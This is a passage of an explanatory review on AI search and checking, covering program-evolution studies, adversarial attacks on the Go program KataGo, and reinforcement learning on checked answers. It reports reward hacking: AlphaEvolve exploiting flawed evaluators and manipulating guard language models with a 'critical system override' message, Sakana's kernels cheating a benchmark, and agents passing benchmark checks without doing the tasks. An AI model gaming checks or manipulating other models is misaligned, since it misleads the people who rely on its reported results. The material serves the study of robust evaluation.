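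AlphaEvolve's code is private, so the researchers compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. They used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and spent $20 per method on each. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are five of the problems:

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
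|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Points avoiding small triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, since AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. The spheres are the clearest case where the baselines were not enough. Evolution alone was not enough either, since ShinkaEvolve did worst of all.

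Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that involved writing programs for hard optimisation problems. In ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, six times, but repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE only twice. The main weakness of the mathematical comparison is that Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck could have decided some of the close results.

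Another test compared the methods on designing a procedure that questions a language model several times to solve competition mathematics problems. The checker was noisy, because the same procedure scored differently each time it ran, so a search that picked the highest of many scores was partly selecting for luck. The accuracy of the winning procedures fell by more than 10% on the next year's problems, while the accuracy of asking several times and taking the most common answer fell by about 5%.

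### Keeping the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) agrees that most of the machinery is unnecessary but disputes that sampling alone is enough. Its method, Hill Sampling, keeps only the best program found so far. In each round, a language model generates 64 or 512 modified versions of that program, the checker scores them, and the best one replaces the current program if it scores at least as well.

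The comparison covered three problems, using a different open-weight model for each, with three runs per method and the same number of model replies for every method. On packing circles, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. The best run reached 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, in under five hours on eight graphics processors. On Erdős's overlap problem, where a lower bound is better, Hill Sampling also did best, with 0.380898 against AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. On the third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, every method got stuck at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score.

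The two studies define a fair comparison differently. Gideoni and colleagues held spending equal, which counts against methods that put earlier programs into the prompt, because longer prompts cost more. Beck and colleagues held the number of replies equal. Their result is still good evidence that using the checker to guide each round can beat using it only to choose a winner at the end, at least on two of the three problems. They cannot say how far this depends on the language model, because they never ran two models on the same problem in the main comparison.

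On the Erdős problem, they also tried adding parts of the more elaborate systems to Hill Sampling, including several parent programs, separate populations, a preference for unusual programs, and feedback from running the code. None helped significantly, and most made the results worse. On circle packing, adjusting the language model's weights during the search raised the programs' average score but lowered the best score, which is what matters in a search for a record.

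In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (November 2026), Pirazzini and Lange found a modest benefit from evolution when they used ShinkaEvolve to look for faster programs for least-squares problems. Solving one means finding the x that makes Ax as close as possible to b, for a large matrix A, and these problems arise whenever someone fits a straight-line formula to data. With 200 attempts per method, evolution produced a program 1.71 times as fast as the starting one on one task, while the best independent sample was 1.48 times as fast, so evolution's program was 1.16 times as fast as the best sample. On a second task, the advantage was 1.15 times.

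The second task also shows how uncertain such a small difference is. When the researchers split the same 200 attempts between two shorter evolutionary runs, the single long run outperformed the split runs by a factor of 1.23, so the split runs did worse than independent sampling. Evolution also beat an automatic method for tuning the settings of known algorithms, but experts had to choose which settings that method could vary. Pirazzini and Lange acknowledge that the new programs mostly recombine techniques experts already knew.

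*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested a more human-like way of searching, in which a language model had to state a hypothesis, predict a result, write code, run it and explain any difference from the prediction. The system wrote a program for finding short recurring patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool and ran 11 times faster. Smith then tested ten versions of the loop with different parts removed, following a plan fixed in advance. Seven failed to beat independent samples from the same model, and the full version did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as much text. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

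Smith concludes that language models cannot reason beyond what they learned in training, but one researcher's experiment on one problem cannot support so broad a claim. On the held-out test data, the best program from the loop and the best independent sample scored within 0.002 of each other, which could also mean that both were close to the highest score the test allowed.

### Expert advice and the choice of problem

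In several of these comparisons, human input before the search mattered more than the search method. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on the circle problem with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints such as placing larger circles near the centre. All three runs found the best known packing. With a plain prompt, only one of three did. With so few runs, a split this favourable to the hints would happen one time in five even if they made no difference. The same hints made both sampling baselines slightly worse, probably because the prompt addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tended to make.

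Beck and colleagues found no loss on the circle problem when they removed both the hints and the starting code, but removing the starting code made results much worse on the Erdős problem. On the problem about sets, the usual starting code may have held the score down. It looks for sets of numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are spread over a range that can reach millions. After the researchers dropped this code, told the model that the known solution was sparse, and switched to a different model with more running time, the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. Because they made these changes together, the hint about sparsity may explain only part of the gain. In the least-squares study, runs with a bare prompt and a basic starting program never improved on that program.

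A hint can help even if it gives no method. In a Nikodym set, every point in the space lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Mathematicians look for the smallest such sets in the same wrap-around spaces as the Kakeya problem. AlphaEvolve fell well short of a known construction on this problem until Georgiev and colleagues told it how small the set could be. The checker could measure the size of every set AlphaEvolve found, but it could not show that a much smaller one existed. The hint may have led the language model to abandon a decent construction and try another kind.

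People also had to finish some of the work on Nikodym sets. Tao's *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025) starts from a three-dimensional construction by AlphaEvolve. The construction takes a space of q³ points and removes a few surfaces, mainly those of the form (x, y, xⁱy), with i from −4 to 4, excluding 0. These eight surfaces have about q² points each, which suggests a Nikodym set of about q³ − 8q² points. Deep Think wrote a proof and replaced the 4 with a number that could grow with q, which gave a claimed size of about q³ − 2q² log q. That argument turned out to be only heuristic, and making it rigorous gave a weaker bound.

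Changing the problem itself can have the largest effect. For the uncertainty inequality, every method in the table above searched the same family of functions, which mathematicians had chosen in earlier work, and lowered the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed functions with more terms and rewrote the formula to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482. This human-designed change lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the earlier search had.

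### Which tasks needed which ingredients

Human examples were unnecessary in Go, where even random games gave a usable signal and the system did not have to share conventions with anyone. They were important in StarCraft as a guide to exploration, and in Diplomacy as a source of conventions. A developer could guide exploration with any good source of early successes, but human examples are harder to replace as a source of conventions, because following those conventions is part of succeeding.

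Learned guidance helped AlphaDev most when the search started from nothing and branching made program length a poor measure of speed. On the short fixed-length routines, a good starting program or a search designed for the problem could replace learned guidance. In program evolution, the evidence suggests that a capable language model and a well-chosen problem matter more than elaborate machinery, and that building on the best program so far helps somewhat. Most of that evidence comes from runs with small budgets, so it does not rule out that AlphaEvolve's full design helps in long runs on hard problems such as the 11-dimensional spheres.

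All the experiments on program search kept the checker. Even repeated sampling depends on it to pick one program out of as many as 2,000, and without it a user would have to judge which one was best.

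## Attacks and audits: strong players that lose and high scores that mislead

A game-playing program can have serious weaknesses even if its checker scores every game correctly. The Go program KataGo is the best-studied example. If the checker is wrong, a search may find worthless results that score highly, as happened with AlphaEvolve and with a system for writing graphics-card code that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in 2025.

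### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. They chose KataGo, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero does, because it was the strongest Go program available to the public.

An adversary plays its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its tree search also differs from AlphaZero's in that it takes the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, so the attacker must be able to run that network but does not need to see its weights. The adversary starts from random weights and would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

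Their first adversary exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, so they trained a new adversary against it.

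The new adversary found a weakness that was much harder to patch. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the adversary forms a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

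| KataGo's simulations per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search made it harder to beat, although the last two rows are based on so few games that the difference between them could be due to chance. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so search alone is not a practical defence.

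Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not win by becoming a better Go player. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move.

A person can carry out the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the same attack to beat the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

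### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, KataGo's network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against defended versions of KataGo, it won 47% of games against the May network playing with 4,096 simulations per move.

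In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For one defence, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why the program misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players when it used 32,768 simulations per move.

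New adversaries beat all three defences:

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
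| Same | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.) In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the arms race, the separately trained adversary won most games at 512 simulations per move but almost none at 4,096. KataGo also learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually winning more than 95% of games with 256 simulations. This skill did not carry over to rings of a slightly different shape, although a person who knows the trick can defend against all the shapes about equally easily. Producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as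 training KataGo to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think that a way of generating many varied attacks that needs less computing power might still lead to a robust program.

Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly all of its games but fails on rings. The minimax guarantee does not rule this out, because it requires a stable pair of strategies, which KataGo had not reached.

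A correct game result can also mislead a system about the value of a position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines two small games for which a program can compute the true value of every position. During self-play, a player in a lost position sometimes won because the opponent blundered, and the training data then labelled that position as a win. Standard AlphaZero training failed badly on one of the games. An extra training signal fixed this, but it relied on knowing the mathematical rule behind perfect play, which nobody knows for chess or Go.

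Training against a varied population of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues recommend, has helped in other games but has not solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two such methods produced programs harder to exploit than one trained against a fixed opponent. A new program trained to exploit them still learned to beat each one more than half the time. *GARIP* (2026) instead keeps a program close to a running average of its earlier play. This made programs harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello, where ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies that each beat the last. The method has not yet been combined with AlphaZero's kind of search.

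Ordinary matches reveal little about such weaknesses. In a card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), two programs that played each other nearly evenly differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Similarly, AlphaZero's match results against Stockfish and Elmo are good evidence of its strength in normal play, but not of how it would fare against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

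### AlphaEvolve's exploited evaluators

AlphaEvolve's evaluators sometimes accepted false solutions, whereas the rules in the KataGo games always identified the real winner. In their 67-problem study, Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in an evaluator. One common cause was that the evaluator tested a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator might check that a function is never negative by testing it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it falls to −1 halfway between them.

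Something similar happened on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, which was to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stays as large as possible. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up proposing a highly irregular one for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which had worked well on related problems. The area under such a function is a sum of rectangles, so the evaluator could calculate it exactly.

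In another problem, which asked how few triangles a network can contain for a given number of links, the evaluator's scoring method had a geometric flaw. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted on a graph with link density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical. It then joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. The true minimum is a series of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on an arc passes below it, through combinations of densities that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the area under the arcs as possible.

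The researchers replaced the straight lines with bounds that are always valid. Removing links never adds triangles, so the minimum density of triangles at any lower density of links is no higher than each network's own density of triangles. Adding links raises the density of triangles by at most three times the increase in the density of links, which gives a sloping bound at higher densities of links. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

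They had noticed the error because mathematicians had already solved the problem, and AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the proven minimum. An open problem has no proven answer to check a score against. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on 36 of the 67 problems and improved on it slightly on 23. Earlier work gives some independent support to a score that matches it, but a new record has no such support until someone checks it another way.

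Evaluators that contained a language model had a different weakness. In one game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function by asking simple questions of a cheap language model with access to the function. The best programs worded their questions so that the model's replies revealed it. One reply began by stating that it was easy to decide whether "the function 1 / (x + 6)" was periodic. The researchers closed this loophole by limiting replies to yes or no, but the model still often answered incorrectly.

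In another test, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110, guarded by characters who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have earned $110 every time, but they earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood them. After many rewordings, it reached $110 with a message containing a "critical system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth. The winning program got a perfect score by manipulating the models that played the guards instead of solving the puzzle.

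For some problems, the researchers blocked loopholes in advance. When looking for seven cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to lie inside a box with sides of length 100. Otherwise AlphaEvolve might have produced nearly parallel cylinders that appeared to touch only because of rounding errors.

### Sakana AI's speed claims

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels for NVIDIA's graphics chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Import AI (2025) reported that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

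Outside users discovered this within days. One measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code and pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have been a warning. Sakana said in its correction, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system could also find new exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened its evaluation code and promised to revise its paper.

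Such loopholes are common in tests of AI agents. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Leading models could pass 323 of them (16%) by exploiting the checker, even when they had seen only the task description.

### Why stronger search makes checker errors matter more

A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still pass mostly bad results if good ones are rarer still. Suppose that a share p of the candidates is good, that every good candidate passes, and that a share f of the bad ones passes too. The share of passing candidates that are good is then

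p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If one candidate in a million is good and one bad candidate in ten thousand passes, about 1% of the passing candidates are good. Ten million candidates would include about 10 good ones, and about 1,000 bad ones would also pass. On an easier task, where one candidate in a hundred is good, about 99% of the candidates that pass the same checker would be good.

Searches for new records are usually closer to the hard case, because few candidates beat a result that experts have already improved many times. As the record rises, p falls, but f may stay the same.

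Generating more candidates makes the search more likely to run into the checker's errors, though it does not by itself change the share. If one bad candidate in ten thousand passes, the chance of at least one false positive is about 1% for 100 bad candidates, 18% for 2,000 and 63% for 10,000. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate may also discard real solutions, because a false positive can outscore all of them, as the irregular functions did.

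A search that builds on its best candidates also raises f. In AlphaEvolve, a program that exploits the evaluator becomes a high-scoring example in later prompts, so many of the next candidates may use the same exploit. With independent sampling, an exploit in one candidate has no effect on the next.

A better search can also raise p. If a more capable language model made good candidates ten times as common in the example above, the genuine share would rise from 1% to about 9%. A stronger search therefore produces more reliable results only if its ability to solve the problem improves faster than its ability to exploit the checker. In Go, where the rules are exact, more search mostly helped KataGo.

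### Remedies and their gaps

Exact arithmetic removes the rounding errors that a search can exploit. For one problem about the signs of functions, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Sometimes a theorem can guard against these errors instead. In the search for 593 spheres around a central one, the researchers accepted a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰ because they could then prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. They had no such proof for some new sets of evenly spread points on a sphere, which they accepted with an error below 10⁻⁸ and describe only as candidates.

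Rigorous checking can also mean claiming a lower score. For a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa round a corner, the researchers estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 but guarantee only 1.81, which is still above the 1.77 they estimated for the best earlier shape. Exact arithmetic does not help if the evaluator calculates the wrong thing, as in the triangle problem, where it would have given the exact area under the straight lines.

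Tests on new inputs catch results that depend on the inputs used in the search. For a problem about polynomials on a circle, Georgiev and colleagues searched with a moderate number of sample points and tested the final results with more. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the same idea to agents that optimise graphics-card kernels and other algorithms, and scores their code on tasks the agents cannot see. But every finite set of tests leaves some inputs untried, as AlphaDev's 80 test inputs for VarInt did.

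More tests of the same kind may not reveal that a high score is misleading. In a problem about sums and products of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve's sets appeared to beat a long-standing construction for primes around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues worked out that the advantage came from the sets being relatively small and would become negligible as the sets grew. Testing other primes of a similar size would probably have given the same false impression.

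Independent re-checking uses a different method or different people. If a second checker passes a share g of the bad candidates that got through the first, the genuine share becomes

p / (p + fg(1 − p)).

In the earlier example, a second checker that also passes one bad candidate in ten thousand would raise the genuine share from 1% to 99%. This works only if the two checkers make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to pass the same bad candidates, g is close to 1 and the second check adds almost nothing. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues computed areas with a geometry library and confirmed them by sampling many points. The sampling would expose a bug in the library, but not a mistake in how the researchers had stated the problem. Sakana's users could check more independently because they had access to the kernels and ran their own tests.

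Zhong and colleagues propose finding a checker's loopholes before a search does. One side looks for ways to pass the checker without doing the task, the other repairs the checker, and the two repeat this without needing people to patch each task. The nine-round arms race over KataGo had much the same structure. It produced a program that beat the attacks it had seen, but a new adversary still found a different attack that worked.

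## Experiments in training language models on checked answers

Training with verifiable rewards changes the language model itself, whereas an AlphaEvolve run improves only the programs its models write. The developer gives the model problems in mathematics, programming or logic, a checker scores its answers, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. As with AlphaZero, nobody judges the steps that led to a result. But unlike an opponent in self-play, a fixed list of problems doesn't get harder as the model improves.

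### One training step

Training often starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. The model writes a group of answers to each problem. The answers differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to its predicted probabilities. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, it runs tests instead of comparing answers.

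A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A is the answer's "advantage". If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the other six. The update for a correct answer is stronger when fewer answers are correct. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65.

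GRPO also limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of an answer and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole answer, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. AlphaZero's training had more detailed information because its search compared alternatives at every move. An older method for language models trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer, much as AlphaZero's value estimate predicts the result of a game from the current position. GRPO omits this network because it uses a lot of memory and its predictions are hard to get right when the only reward comes at the end.

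### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that a group of eight is informative |
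|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.2% |
| 9 in 10 | 57% |

Self-play keeps a program near the fourth row because its opponent is a copy that improves at the same rate, so the program wins half its games, leaving draws aside. The difficulty of a fixed problem does not adjust to the model's ability. A model that solves the problem once in 1,000 tries learns nothing from more than 99% of its groups, and once it solves the problem almost every time, it again has little to learn.

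*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for training on final answers. One popular method, DAPO, filters out problems for which the model produced no correct answer. This avoids empty updates, but the model still doesn't learn to solve those problems.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn a lot this way without human examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained directly from a base model with GRPO. In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of more than five million answers. It earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers.

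During training, the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

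Some of its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and the checker did not penalise this. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. An intermediate version trained on them followed instructions better but scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later stages raised the score to 79.8%. The developers also added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the model slightly less accurate, but they kept the reward because people preferred the result.

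R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can improve greatly without copying human reasoning, but weaker evidence that it can surpass its supervisors. The AIME problems had known answers, and the average competitor is a much lower standard than the best mathematicians. R1-Zero also started with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero, because its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from stronger systems.

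### The dispute over new ability

A model whose score rises may have learned new ways to solve problems, or it may just be using the ones it had more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

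pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly measures which problems the model can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they came from, mostly Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

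The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 similar ones it had not seen. The results are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
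| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the model's reliability on new problems and barely reduced the range of problems it could solve. The next 300 steps helped mainly on the training problems. On new problems, they raised pass@1 by only about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four points.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls, because pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

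Lucky guesses probably do not explain the result, although more attempts allow more of them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that a model could answer by guessing and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. Of the six problems they could judge, the base model had at least one valid solution for five and the trained model for four. Programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, showed the same pattern as mathematics.

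The trained model also solved few problems that the base model could not. In one comparison on the AIME, the base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a test on only two problems, the researchers found that the base model was already likely to write answers like the trained model's.

Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, known as distillation, instead raised the smaller model's score for both few and many attempts. The smaller model could therefore learn more than it had from its own attempts. Yue and colleagues contrast language models with AlphaGo Zero, which could start from random moves. Random text almost never solves a problem, so a language model needs what it learned from human writing to produce answers worth rewarding. That knowledge also keeps most of its attempts close to familiar methods.

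*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses how training can also narrow the range of methods that a model uses. Suppose a model has two methods that both solve a problem, and uses one more often than the other. If it trains on its own correct answers, as in the earlier STaR technique, the more common method grows faster and eventually replaces the other. GRPO gives both methods the same advantage, so on average their ratio stays the same. But the rarer method can still disappear through chance differences in which answers the model samples. The model can solve that problem without it, but may need it for another.

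NVIDIA researchers reached a different conclusion in ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. On some tasks, the starting model never produced a correct answer however many times they sampled it, whereas the trained model succeeded every time. This is hard to explain as a small gain in reliability, but it does not show that the starting model's chance of success was zero. A model that fails 256 times in a row could have a success rate of about 1%.

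The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model actually writes, so in a strict sense it always builds on existing behaviour. But practice on easier problems can make a solution to a harder one more likely, until the model writes it and training can reinforce it. AlphaZero improved in a similar way. Its first, random games could in principle have contained any sequence of brilliant moves, but that does not mean it already knew how to play chess. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right answer given enough attempts, so their measure is meaningful only for practical numbers of attempts.

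Another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, raised doubts about whether higher scores come from checking answers. It trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, unconnected to whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. The model already tended to reason by writing computer code, which helped its accuracy, and training made it do so more often. Random rewards cancel out on average, but GRPO's limit on each update favoured what the model already tended to write. Models from other families, such as Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards. A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that the checker taught the model anything. This matters because many experiments, including most of those by Yue and colleagues, used Qwen models.

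*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then gives the model targeted guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new methods reliable. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The result shows that training can extend the range of problems a base model can solve, but because the method includes a teacher, it does not show that a checker alone could do so.

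These experiments mostly used models that are small by 2026 standards. The mathematical results of OpenAI's Astra show that language models can now exceed their supervisors, but not how much of that ability came from training on checked answers and how much from the text the model learned from.

### Problems that a model sets for itself

A model could set its own problems and adjust their difficulty as it improves, which would restore some of what an equal opponent provides. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tried this in *Absolute Zero* (2025), where one language model set and solved programming problems. To set a problem, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. The computer can check all three kinds of answer.

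The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. If it succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the reward for setting the problem is

1 − s if s is above zero, and 0 if it is zero.

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solves gets nothing. This favors problems that are difficult but solvable. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained this way, without any problems written by people. Their scores on tests of mathematics and programming rose by an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

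The analogy with self-play is incomplete. In chess, a stronger opponent always forces a player to get better at chess, but a harder programming problem might only be more tedious, such as predicting the result of a long and pointless calculation. The reward measures difficulty, not whether a problem is worth learning to solve. The researchers also had to choose the three types of problem, all of which a computer could check exactly. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts will usually earn its setter no reward, so the training stays close to what the model can already do.

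### Training on one open problem

An open mathematical problem has no known answer, but it may be possible to score proposed solutions. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to train a language model on a single problem while searching for a better solution. The aim is one excellent result, so it does not matter if the model gets worse at everything else.

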